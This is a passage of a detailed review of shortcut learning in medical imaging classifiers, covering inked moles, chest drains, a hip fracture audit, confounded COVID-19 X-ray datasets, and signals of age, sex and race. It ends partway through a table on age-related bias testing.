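The AUC fell much less than the specificity. If ink raised every score by the same amount, the ranking that AUC measures would not change, but many harmless moles would cross the threshold for melanoma. In a clinic where only some lesions are inked, an inked mole could outrank an uninked melanoma, and the AUC would fall more than it did here.

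Winkler and colleagues suggest that the model learned the association because ink was more common on melanomas in its training images. The cropped images produced fewer false alarms than images that never had any ink, so cropping may also have helped by removing something else around the lesion that raised the scores, or by making the lesion fill more of the picture. The experiment cannot separate these effects because cropping does both.

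The product had done well against specialists. *Man against machine reloaded* (Haenssle, Fink and colleagues, 2020) compared its June 2019 version, sold as Moleanalyzer Pro, with 96 dermatologists on 100 cases of skin cancer and benign lesions. When the dermatologists saw only the dermoscopic image, their treatment decisions had a sensitivity of 89.0% and a specificity of 80.7%. When they also had an ordinary close-up photograph and the patient's age, sex and lesion site, sensitivity rose to 94.1% and specificity was 80.4%. The software's sensitivity was 95.0% at a threshold chosen to match that specificity. At its normal threshold, the software was right in 84.0% of cases, compared with 88.5% for dermatologists with more than five years' experience who had all the information.

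The product performed about as well as dermatologists, but it classified more than half of the benign moles as melanoma when they had ink around them. Comparing overall accuracy would not reveal this unless the test included many inked benign moles. If the only inked lesions in the test were melanomas, the ink would raise the product's score.

### Rulers and scale bars

In a better-known story, a skin cancer classifier learned that a ruler beside a lesion means cancer, because dermatologists tend to measure the lesions that worry them. The usual source is a remark by one classifier's developers, who had noticed the tendency in their own work but gave no figures. The story is plausible, especially given the ink experiment, but the remark doesn't show how large the effect was or whether the ruler itself caused it.

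Researchers tested the effect of scale bars, the small printed rulers that appear in many dermoscopic images. They ran the same commercial product, by then trained on more than 150,000 images, on seven sets of images of the same 107 moles and 23 melanomas. One set had no scale bars, and the researchers digitally added bars from different manufacturers to the other six. Some of the bars led the product to classify more benign moles as melanoma. Because adding a bar digitally changes no other pixels, the comparison is better controlled than one that uses a second photograph.

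A paired comparison shows that an object changes the model's answer, but not why. Adding a bar could raise the score because the model had learned to associate bars with melanoma, or because the added bar looked unlike anything in its training images, so the result does not confirm the story about the ruler. To find the reason, researchers would also have to count how often the object appeared with each diagnosis in the training data.

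### Chest drains

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube between the ribs to let the air out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a public copy of CheXNet, a chest X-ray model. CheXNet's developers had presented it in 2017 as radiologist-level at detecting pneumonia. The model was trained on X-rays from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues also used.

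A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The researchers then labelled which pneumothorax films in the test set showed a drain and scored the two groups separately. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 had matched the published performance and did not reveal this gap. About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain.

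Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this *hidden stratification*, meaning that a single label covers distinct groups of patients that nobody has labelled separately, and the model does much worse on some of them. The arithmetic explains how a weak group can stay hidden. If a fraction w of the diseased patients have a drain, and both groups are compared with the same healthy films, then

AUC (all) = w × AUC (drain) + (1 − w) × AUC (no drain)

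The average depends mostly on the larger group. With w = 0.8, the formula gives 0.91 rather than the reported 0.87, so the three published figures probably do not come from exactly the same films. This difference of 0.04 is small compared with the 0.17 gap between the two groups.

Films showing a drain are common because patients have more X-rays after treatment. A patient arrives short of breath and has an X-ray, and a doctor sees the collapsed lung and inserts a drain. The patient then has more X-rays to check the position of the drain and whether the lung is expanding again. If the lung has not fully expanded, these later films are also labelled "pneumothorax". A dataset built from old records can therefore contain many films taken after the diagnosis and comparatively few taken when it still had to be made. Accuracy on the films with drains has little practical value because a doctor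 has already made the diagnosis.

Suppose a model detects 95% of the collapsed lungs that have drains and 50% of those that don't. If 80% have drains, it detects 86% overall. But if an emergency department used it to find collapsed lungs nobody had noticed, it would detect 50%, because those patients wouldn't have drains yet. They are also the patients in the most danger, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

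A chest drain appears in an image because a doctor has already made the diagnosis, so a model that relies on the drain is partly reproducing that doctor's conclusion. Surgical ink is a similar cue because it marks skin that a surgeon already found suspicious. Neither cue is available when the model is used before a doctor has examined the patient.

### Is it the drain or the size of the collapse?

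Comparing drained and undrained lungs does not show whether the model used the drain or merely found the drained cases easier. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, had better data for answering this. They collected 3,062 chest X-rays of patients lying on their backs at a Munich hospital. Each X-ray had labels for the size of the collapse and for any chest drain, including drains in patients whose lungs had not collapsed.

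The size of the collapse does not seem to explain the gap. Among patients with a collapse on one side, 75% of those with the smallest collapses had a tube, as did 78% of those with medium ones and 72% of those with the largest. Tubes also appeared in 12.7% of patients without a pneumothorax, so reliance on tubes could be tested more directly. A model that relies on them should do worst when the collapsed lungs have no tube and the normal ones do. Accuracy did fall in that comparison, and older algorithms trained only on public data with no marking of the diseased area could lose all ability to tell the two groups apart.

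Rueckel and colleagues then tried to reduce the problem by showing the network where the disease was. Experts outlined the collapsed part of the lung in the training films, and the network had to learn to find that outline as well as give a diagnosis. They compared two versions:

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased training films with an outline | 47% | 100% |
| AUC, patients with a tube | 0.767 | 0.892 |
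| AUC, patients without a tube | 0.601 | 0.831 |
| AUC, all patients with a one-sided collapse | 0.726 | 0.877 |

Here the weighted-average formula reproduces the overall figures to within rounding. Algorithm 2 did better on both groups but gained more on patients without a tube, so the gap shrank from 0.166 to 0.061. For collapses wider than a centimetre, the effect of tubes on Algorithm 2 was no longer statistically significant.

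The outlines probably explain much of Algorithm 2's advantage, but the comparison does not isolate their effect. Algorithm 2 also trained on films from several other clinical sites, and about 3% of its training films came from the hospital that supplied the test data. Algorithm 1 had only public data. A cleaner experiment would train both versions on the same films, with outlines for only one.

A later benchmark, *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (2022), found that CheXNet performed poorly on pneumothoraces without tubes and notably better when tubes were present. In a separate set of patients from the same study, the combined readings of radiology residents outperformed CheXNet.

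### A commercial product in 2026

Not every product shows this pattern. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested Fujifilm's CXR-AID, which the University of Tokyo Hospital had been using since 2023. They assessed each side of the chest separately, using CT scans taken within six hours to confirm that 114 sides had a pneumothorax and 340 did not. The software marks suspicious areas on a heat map, and a detection counted only if the marked area included a place where the CT showed air outside the lung. This is a stricter test than checking whether the whole film gets a high score.

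The software found 34 of the 50 pneumothoraces with a chest tube (68%) and 42 of the 64 without one (66%). Of its 19 false alarms, ten came from skin folds and only two from medical devices outside the body. Sensitivity depended far more on size, at 97.4% for collapses more than 35 millimetres across and 44.9% for smaller ones. The software also did poorly on collapses in the lower part of the lung. Its overall sensitivity was 61.0% and its specificity 94.3%. Three intensive care specialists working without it, on a partly different selection of films, had a sensitivity of 65.6% and a specificity of 90.9%.

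This is reassuring, but with so few cases the comparison could have missed a true difference of ten or fifteen percentage points. It also cannot rule out reliance on tubes, because Nakamura and colleagues did not adjust for the size of the collapse. A drain removes air, so the drained collapses may have been smaller and harder to see. If they were, the model could have reached equal sensitivity by using the tube as a cue.

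### Auditing a hip fracture detector

Researchers check for ink or drains because they already suspect a problem or have come across one by chance. An audit is a more systematic search for groups on which a model fails. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports an audit of the Adelaide hip fracture detector that had kept its AUC of 0.99 on matched patients.

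The researchers first compared the model with five radiologists on 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips. The AUC was 0.994 for the model and 0.969 for the radiologists. At its chosen threshold, the model missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm. Its sensitivity of 95.5% and specificity of 99.5% were both better than those of any doctor in the study.

The audit began with groups defined in advance. Splitting the patients by age and sex revealed nothing unusual. The model was slightly less accurate in patients over 80, but so were the radiologists. Next, a radiologist listed the types of fracture and labelled every fracture by type, a method the researchers call schema completion. The model did better than the radiologists on most types. The radiologists did better on subtle fractures, with an AUC of 0.982 against the model's 0.964, but there were only nine of these.

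The 2019 paper on hidden stratification had shown the weakness more clearly in a larger test of the same detector. Sensitivity was 98.1% across all 643 fractures, but 90.0% for the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% for the 81 in the cervical region, part of the neck of the thigh bone. A difference of this size is easy to miss with a small test set.

The most striking weakness was with abnormal bones, a group that neither list contained. When a radiologist looked at all ten mistakes together, hips with abnormal bones seemed too common among them. The model might have been right about many similar hips, so to calculate an error rate, the researchers also labelled the abnormal bones in the images it had got right. In the whole test set, they found six hips with severe deformities or Paget's disease, a disorder that disturbs the structure of bone. The model was wrong about three of these six (50%), compared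 with seven of the other 394 images (1.8%).

Three mistakes in six cases gives only a very rough estimate of the error rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 88% by the usual exact method. The researchers also chose this group because they had seen errors in it, which tends to exaggerate the rate. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), who set out the audit method in *The medical algorithmic audit*, advise treating such findings as leads to confirm in a larger sample. A hospital might still reasonably avoid using the detector on deformed hips until then.

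One of the other missed fractures was badly displaced and should have been obvious. Saliency maps suggested a possible reason. They tended to highlight the inner edge of the neck of the thigh bone but rarely the outer edge, even where the bone was visibly broken. The inner edge forms part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that radiologists check for breaks. In the missed case, the displaced pieces happened to line up into something like an intact curve. If this explanation is right, the model was using a sign that radiologists use but neglecting others they would also check. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a single case can't confirm the explanation, and saliency maps have failings of their own.

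The detector also had trouble with 81 hip X-rays at Stanford. Its AUC was still 0.980, but at the threshold chosen in Adelaide its sensitivity fell to 75.0%, and it missed ten of 40 fractures. The researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 to catch over 95% of them. As with the inked moles, the scores shifted but the ranking stayed largely intact. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would have expected the detector to work at the Adelaide threshold.

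The audit found that a model with fewer errors than radiologists made some errors that radiologists would not, though it uncovered no shortcut like the chest drain. Liu and colleagues consider it normal for a model's errors to differ from those of radiologists. They attribute 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging to failures of perception, such as not searching the whole image or stopping after the first abnormality. Software does not tire during a search, so its mistakes tend to be different ones. They also propose that auditors count a correct answer as an error if the model clearly reached it by a flawed process, since the same process is likely to fail later; this rule would cover a pneumothorax detected from its drain.

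### Objects nobody thought to label

These comparisons depend on somebody suspecting the right object. A radiologist had to notice that the missed pneumothoraces lacked drains before anyone could count such cases. Liu and colleagues describe the number of possible confounding factors as close to infinite, so auditors have to choose the most worrying ones to check. But if they check 20 unrelated groups at the usual 5% significance level, on average one will look significant by chance.

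Reading through errors helps to find unexpected groups, but only if the pattern is visible and common enough to recognise. It is also more likely to find cues that make the model fail. If every diseased patient in the test set had a drain, there would be no missed cases without drains to notice, and the model would look excellent. Some differences are not visible objects, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) both point out that they may not match anything in the records either.

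A performance gap between groups can have causes other than a shortcut. In a public collection of limb X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a model detecting "abnormal" films had an AUC of 0.98 on films showing metal implants and 0.76 on films showing degenerative joint disease. Joint wear is harder to see than a metal plate, but the labels were also poor. Only 60% of the films with degenerative disease had been marked abnormal, perhaps because radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports.

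Automated searches can reduce the reliance on hunches. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax films by the model's internal numbers, chest drains appeared in 84% of films in the group with few errors and 17% of films in the group with many. The method failed to separate the limb X-rays with metal implants from the rest. A person also still had to look at the groups to work out how they differed.

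## COVID-19 chest X-rays: labels and positioning tested by editing the image

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers described hundreds of models for detecting the disease in chest scans, often with reported accuracies above 90%. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed the 61 best-documented papers up to October 2020 and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. That same month, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reported on the cues that such models use. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021. They edited existing X-rays because, unlike the researchers who imaged moles with and without ink, they could not take the same X-ray twice under different conditions.

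### Positives from one source, negatives from another

Few hospitals had released COVID-19 X-rays in early 2020, so many developers took their positive X-rays from GitHub-COVID, a public collection of images copied from journal articles and websites, and their negative ones from older collections. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this arrangement in their Dataset I, which combined 408 positive X-rays from GitHub-COVID with the 112,120 X-rays in the NIH collection.

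In this dataset, the source of a film and its diagnosis coincide completely, so a program that only named the source, like the one Zech and colleagues ran, would have an AUC of 1. This also makes some remedies useless. For example, a training method that penalises a network for retaining information about the source would penalise it equally for learning the diagnosis.

Dataset II was meant to be fairer. Its 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative films all came from the Valencia region of Spain, and the same research team published both collections. But the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different years.

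Some developers used even worse controls. Roberts and colleagues found that 16 of the 61 papers took their controls from a set of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five, so a model could do well by telling children from adults. The same set appears in 20 of the 46 papers listed in *Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* (Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues, 2023). It was still appearing in 2026, when *Federated learning with swarm intelligence for efficient and secure medical image analysis* described its 5,856 X-rays as a "COVID-19 dataset". The set was already online in 2018, so it cannot contain any cases of COVID-19.

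### Half the performance lost

DeGrave and colleagues trained a convolutional network, of a type that several of the published models used, on one of the two datasets. They tested it on new films from that dataset and on films from the other, then swapped the datasets and repeated the experiment. Both times, the network did very well on films from the dataset it was trained on and poorly on films from the other. The model trained on Dataset I lost half of its predictive performance on Dataset II. If performance means how far the AUC is above 0.5, a nearly perfect AUC would fall to about 0.75.

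*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) reported larger drops with a similar design. A model trained on COVID-19 X-rays from Hannover and ordinary pneumonia X-rays from NIH had an AUC of 1.00 on new X-rays from these sources and 0.38, worse than guessing, on X-rays from other sources. When both classes in the training data came from the Valencia collections, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63.

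DeGrave and colleagues tested explanations for the drop other than a shortcut. One was that the network was so large that it had fitted accidental details of the training films. But the gap was no smaller with a smaller network, or with a logistic regression (a simple weighted sum) on features from a network pretrained on everyday photographs. Another was that the labelling scheme was at fault, since the network predicted 14 other findings along with COVID-19, but a version that predicted a single label did no better.

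The remaining possibility was that "positive" meant different things in the two datasets. Films in journal articles usually show visible disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have a normal X-ray. The researchers therefore relabelled the Valencia films, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap persisted, so a difference in labels is an unlikely explanation. It is still possible because journals may also favour severe or unusual cases, and the new labels recorded only whether signs were present.

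### Finding candidate cues

To find out which cues the model might be using, DeGrave and colleagues first made saliency maps with a method called Expected Gradients. It compares a film x with many reference films x′, here COVID-negative films from the training set. The importance of pixel i is

φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (slope of the output with respect to pixel i)

with the slope measured at random points on the way from x′ to x. A pixel scores high if it differs from the reference films and if changing it would move the output.

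The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted the left/right markers, arrows from the journal figures, the edges of the film, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The map for one COVID-positive film was brightest in the bottom corners. Such maps can mislead, so the researchers treated them as a source of hypotheses.

They then trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. They used a type called CycleGAN, which has one generator that makes COVID-negative X-rays look positive and another that does the reverse. An X-ray that passes through both should come back unchanged, a requirement that limits unnecessary changes.

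These generators made the lungs more opaque when adding COVID-19 and clearer when removing it, as a radiologist would expect. So the training X-rays contained real signs of disease that a network could learn. But the generators also added or removed markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image's borders.

CycleGAN learns from the two groups of films, not from the classifiers, so its edits show how the groups differ, but not necessarily what the classifiers use. The researchers therefore ran the edited films through their classifiers, whose predictions reliably switched to match the group each film had been edited to resemble, so the edited features must include most of what the classifiers relied on. But CycleGAN had changed several features of each film at once, including the lungs, and the researchers could not tell from this result whether the classifiers relied on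 signs of disease, the markers, or both.

### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

The researchers next altered one feature at a time. They swapped only the small patches containing the left/right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. Pasting anything into an X-ray leaves unnatural edges, which alone might change a network's output, so as a control they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size and measured how much each swap changed the output.

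They also tested the position of the shoulders, which tended to be at the top edge of the positive films and slightly lower in the negative ones. They moved the collarbones and shoulders of a negative film into its top corners. As a control, they moved random patches of the same size to the same corners.

The table gives the shifts in log odds, the scale on which the network sums evidence. The last column is calculated from the reported p-values. Each p-value is (r + 1)/(n + 1), where r is how many of the n random edits had a stronger effect.

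| Edit | Change in log odds | Odds of COVID-19 | Random edits with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film receives the negative film's marker | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative film receives the positive film's marker | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Negative film's shoulders moved to the top | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

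If the model gave an X-ray a 0.01% chance of showing COVID-19, a shift as large as the one from the new marker would raise that to about 99%, and a shift as large as the one from the shoulders would raise it to about 7%.

This is direct evidence that the model used both cues, since the marker swaps left the lungs unchanged and the random edits rule out a general sensitivity to pasting. But the reported shifts come from individual films, so they don't show how often a marker would change a diagnosis across a test set. The control could also have been stricter, because a random patch is mostly tissue or dark background, while a marker is bright and sharp-edged. Pasting in a different marker from the same source would have shown whether the model responded to the style of marker typical of COVID-19 films or to any marker in that place.

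### Image editors in 2026

Newer generative models can make edits that are impossible with cut and paste. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that adds a disease to a real chest X-ray from a written prompt. Two radiologists judged about 93% of 800 edited films realistic. When the researchers added one disease to films with no findings, current diagnostic models also gave higher scores for other diseases. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, raised the score for hernia.

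Some of these increases may be correct, because the editor often changed more than the prompt requested. For most of the other diseases, adding the disease also produced an enlarged heart in 35–50% of films. The hernia result is harder to explain this way. Training on both edited and real films reduced the effect. It also raised the AUC for pneumonia from 0.678 to 0.746 on NIH films, but only from 0.664 to 0.675 on films from Spain.

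*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to change the direction from which an X-ray appears to have been taken. The researchers trained models to detect fluid around the lung, with different degrees of bias in the direction of the view. When they tested these models on edited images, they found shortcuts that ordinary accuracy figures had missed. A separate classifier confirmed the new view in 99.6% of the edited images but matched the original label for fluid in only 72.6%. Part of that shortfall must be the classifier's own error. The rest would mean that the edit had disturbed the signs of disease, so a changed diagnosis would no longer prove that the model used the view. Exchanging a small marker is a cruder edit, but the researcher knows exactly which pixels have changed.

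### Shortcuts that pass an external test

DeGrave and colleagues point out that several cues in their X-rays could also work at new hospitals, so an external test would not show that a model relies on them. Technicians usually take a chest X-ray from back to front with the patient standing, but they X-ray very sick patients from front to back. Hospitals everywhere do this, so the direction of the X-ray can be linked to severe illness in both the training data and the external test data.

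Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 70% of COVID-19 patients have a front-to-back film, compared with 20% of other patients. A model that recognises only the projection has an AUC of (0.70 + 0.80)/2 = 0.75 at both. Its AUC does not drop between the internal and external tests, even though it does not use the lungs.

To check whether this could happen, the researchers trained networks to predict the patient's sex and the projection. Both predictions stayed accurate on the other dataset. This shows that networks can read these cues in both datasets, but not that the COVID-19 models used them. The evidence is stronger for positioning. The shoulder experiment showed that a model used it, and average images of the four collections showed similar differences in position between positive and negative films in both datasets.

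DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of that performance disappeared at the new hospitals, and shortcuts present at both the original and new hospitals could explain some of the rest. The estimate is plausible but rough, because some of the loss may have come from real signs becoming harder to detect when film quality changed, and nobody measured how much of the remaining half came from position, sex or projection. A matched test set like the one for hip fractures, with the same proportions of each sex and projection among infected and uninfected patients, would have given a better estimate.

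Ben Ahmed and colleagues also suspected that shortcuts could carry over to films from other hospitals. On films from an Arkansas hospital that neither model had trained on, their Valencia model was right 88% of the time and their Hannover model 68%. But all the Arkansas patients had COVID-19, so a model that called every film positive would have scored 100%. The Valencia model may have scored higher simply because it called films positive more often.

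### Cropping to the lungs does not remove the source

Cropping out markers and borders does not fully solve the problem. Ben Ahmed and colleagues cropped their films to a box around the lungs, but their model still failed on films from new sources.

Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, ran a more severe test by reversing the sources. They used two collections, one from Valencia and one called COVIDx, assembled from six public repositories. Both contained positive and negative films. They trained four networks on positives from COVIDx and negatives from Valencia, then tested them on positives from Valencia and negatives from COVIDx. Sensitivity, the share of positive films correctly identified, fell from 84–94% on new films from the training sources to 4–8% on the reversed sources.

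When the training sources were swapped, sensitivity was higher, at 42–80%, but precision (the share of positive answers that were right) was only 0.30–0.44. With 300 films in each class, these figures imply that the networks labeled about 95% or more of the uninfected Valencia patients as infected. In both experiments, the networks gave nearly every Valencia film the label that Valencia films had carried in training.

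Dhont and colleagues then blacked out everything except the lungs before training. Networks trained on COVIDx still did well on COVIDx and poorly on Valencia. The researchers conclude that the cue was in overall pixel values, such as contrast and noise, even though they had standardised every image's brightness.

Models may also use the shape of the lungs, which remains visible when the background is blacked out. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to identify which of four large public collections a chest X-ray came from. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best network was right for 99.3% of films cropped to the lungs with the top corners blacked out, and for 99.0% of images showing only the tissue of the heart and lungs. Given only thin white outlines of the organs and bones, it was still right for 88.6%. These figures measure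 how well a network can identify an X-ray's source, but they don't show whether diagnostic models use that information.

The evidence about contrast and sharpness is better. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) randomly split about 47,000 normal pre-pandemic X-rays into two groups and altered the contrast or the sharpness of one group. Because the split was random and none of the patients had any findings, a network trained to separate the groups could learn only that alteration. On COVIDx, a COVID-19 collection, these networks separated infected from uninfected patients with AUCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three COVID-19 collections curated by medical institutions, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance.

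Cues from outside the lungs also predict the diagnosis. Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, trained networks to detect ordinary pneumonia in X-rays with the lungs removed. The AUCs were about 0.88, 0.79 and 0.74 on three public datasets. Some of the remaining information could be medically relevant, since pneumonia patients may differ from healthy people in posture, age or heart size, but a radiologist would not use it to diagnose pneumonia.

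### Models trained on one hospital system's patients

For the marker and shoulder experiments, DeGrave and colleagues trained their own models, designed to resemble published ones. The published models' training data had the same weakness, and at least one of those models failed in a similar way. Dhont and colleagues tested the original version of COVID-Net, a well-known public model. On COVIDx, it detected 77% of infected patients, and 99% of its positive results were correct. On the Valencia films, it detected only 41% of infected patients, and 55% of its positive results were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

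Models trained on better data have held up better. Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained on COVIDx with one trained on films from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals in the same months:

| Training films | Internal AUC | External AUC (three collections) |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75–0.79 |

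The Henry Ford result shows that a network can learn cues for COVID-19 from chest X-rays that carry over to other hospitals. Those cues may not all be in the lungs, because a model that relied partly on projection could produce the same steady scores.

The same uncertainty applies to a model that outperformed radiologists. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* reports AUCs of 0.925 on internal films and 0.839 and 0.798 on two external sets. On the internal films, the model was right in 77.0% of cases, while seven radiologists averaged 52.4%. The model correctly classified 17 of the 38 test films from infected patients that had originally been reported as normal, while no radiologist in the study got more than two right. It may have detected faint signs of disease that radiologists miss, and saliency maps highlighted lung lesions.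 But it could also have used the projection or the patient's position, and neither the external AUCs nor the comparison with radiologists rules this out.

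## Cues in the body: age, sex, race and signs doctors do not read

Age and sex affect a patient's bones, fat and organs, so a hospital cannot keep these cues out of an X-ray as it can keep ink out of a photograph of a mole. Both are also related to many diseases, so a model could benefit from them at any hospital. The body may also contain signs of disease that no textbook lists. A model that used one of these would be valuable, but its test scores could look much like those of a model that only estimates age.

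### Age and sex on a chest X-ray

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, studied 1,296 hospital patients whose lungs had suddenly stopped supplying enough oxygen. Doctors often find it hard to tell whether the cause is pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Before turning to diagnosis, the researchers trained networks to predict facts about the patient from the film. They repeated part of the work on two large public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The AUCs were:

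| Trait | Hospital's own patients | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Aged 63 or over (60 in MIMIC-CXR) | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 0.91 | – | – |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | – | – |
| Black | 0.66 | – | – |
| Insured through Medicaid | – | 0.70 | – |
| Married | – | 0.65 | – |

Saliency maps highlighted breast tissue and the shoulder blades when the network predicted sex, and bones and joints when it predicted age. The network probably used signs of age to predict Medicaid insurance, since insurance leaves no direct trace in the chest and a patient's age alone predicted it as well as the X-ray did, with an AUC of 0.70.

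Jabbour and colleagues then trained networks to diagnose heart failure from data in which a trait and the disease coincided completely. In the experiment on sex, all the training patients with heart failure were of one sex and all those without it were of the other. On a test set of 111 patients in which sex and heart failure were unrelated, the network's AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network whose training data had no such link. For pneumonia, the same manipulation lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.53 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 on CheXpert. Linking disease to age, body mass index, race, insurance or marital status also lowered the AUC. Linking it to pacemakers did not, but only 9% of the patients had one, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

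Real records rarely contain such a complete overlap. The experiment shows that networks take this kind of shortcut when it is available, but not how much an ordinary imbalance would worsen diagnosis. The effect also depends on how easily a network can detect the cue. In a further test, the researchers smoothed the films slightly, using one filter strength for patients with heart failure and another for the rest. Diagnosis clearly worsened when a network could tell the two strengths apart with an AUC of 0.98 or 0.85, but not when the AUC was only 0.73.

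They also found a partial remedy. They trained a network on pneumonia, using data without the unwanted link, then froze everything except its last layer and retrained that layer on the skewed heart failure data. The last layer can only reweight features the network has already learned, which limits how much it can learn to rely on the patient's age. With training data skewed by age, the AUC rose from 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77) to 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92). The method requires a related disease with fairly clean data. In the experiments with filters, most of the benefit disappeared when the pneumonia data were strongly skewed too.

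### Race, which radiologists cannot see

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White) from scans. Radiologists generally believe nobody can do this. On chest X-rays, the AUCs were 0.94–0.99 in internal tests and 0.91–0.98 in external ones. They were 0.87 and 0.90 on chest CT scans from two outside sources, and 0.81 on mammograms.

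The researchers define race as a social category rather than a biological one, which makes the result harder to explain. They tried many explanations:

| What the model had to work with | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index only | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age only | 0.61 |
| Disease labels only | 0.61 or lower |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |
| X-rays of patients with no finding | 0.94 |
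| X-rays with the brightest areas, mostly bone, removed | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-rays, after training on data with an equal distribution of diseases | 0.75 |

The recorded facts about patients predicted race poorly, and most changes to the images made little difference. The 0.75 result is an exception. It might mean that differences in disease contributed more than the labels suggest, or only that balancing the diseases left fewer films to train on.

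Cropping or filtering the films would not stop the networks from predicting race. In most cases, they predicted it almost as well from one ninth of a film as from the whole film. They also still predicted race when the researchers removed everything except fine detail, which left pictures that the team's own radiologists could not recognise as X-rays.

Jabbour and colleagues' networks had reached an AUC of only 0.66 for predicting race. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the networks' pretraining may have limited their performance. The dataset is a simpler explanation, since it had fewer than 1,000 patients for training and only 9% of the patients were Black. The same networks were also worse at predicting age than those trained on the large collections.

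Race may be easier to detect in some types of scan than in others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a 2022 study of heart ultrasound videos, found that predictions of age and sex remained accurate at a second institution. Predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well, and seemed to depend on other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

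None of this shows that a diagnostic model uses race, because Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks only to predict it. They acknowledge that they did not establish new differences in accuracy between racial groups. They also write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability", but none of their experiments tested what a diagnosis depends on.

### Turning the age signal up and down

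Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, set out to test use directly. Their method, ShorT, varies how much a model knows about a trait and checks whether its errors change accordingly. For age and pleural effusion, it works as follows:

1. Train a network with two outputs, one for effusion and one for age, that share the same internal features.
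2. Change how strongly the age output influences those features during training. A positive setting makes them carry more information about age, and a negative setting pushes that information out.
3. Freeze the features and train a simple new predictor of age on them. Its average error in years shows how much the features reveal about age.
4. Measure how much the model's effusion errors vary with the patient's age.
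5. Repeat with 25 settings and five random starts for each, then check whether the models that know more about age are also the less fair ones.

For step 4, the researchers fit two curves relating a patient's age to the chance of a positive answer, one for patients with effusion and one for patients without. Their average steepness, s, is called *separation*. The odds of a positive answer change by a factor of about e^(10s) per decade of age, so a separation of 0.01 means a change of about 10%, and 0 means that the error rates have no steady trend with age.

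An effusion model trained on the NIH films without an age output still contained some information about age. Age predictions based on the model were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age every time and 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age.

Brown and colleagues ran the test on the original data and on two altered versions. In one, they dropped patients to widen the age gap between those with and without effusion, and in the other they made the two groups' ages match.

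| Training data | Age gap | Mean AUC | Correlation between age error and separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 |
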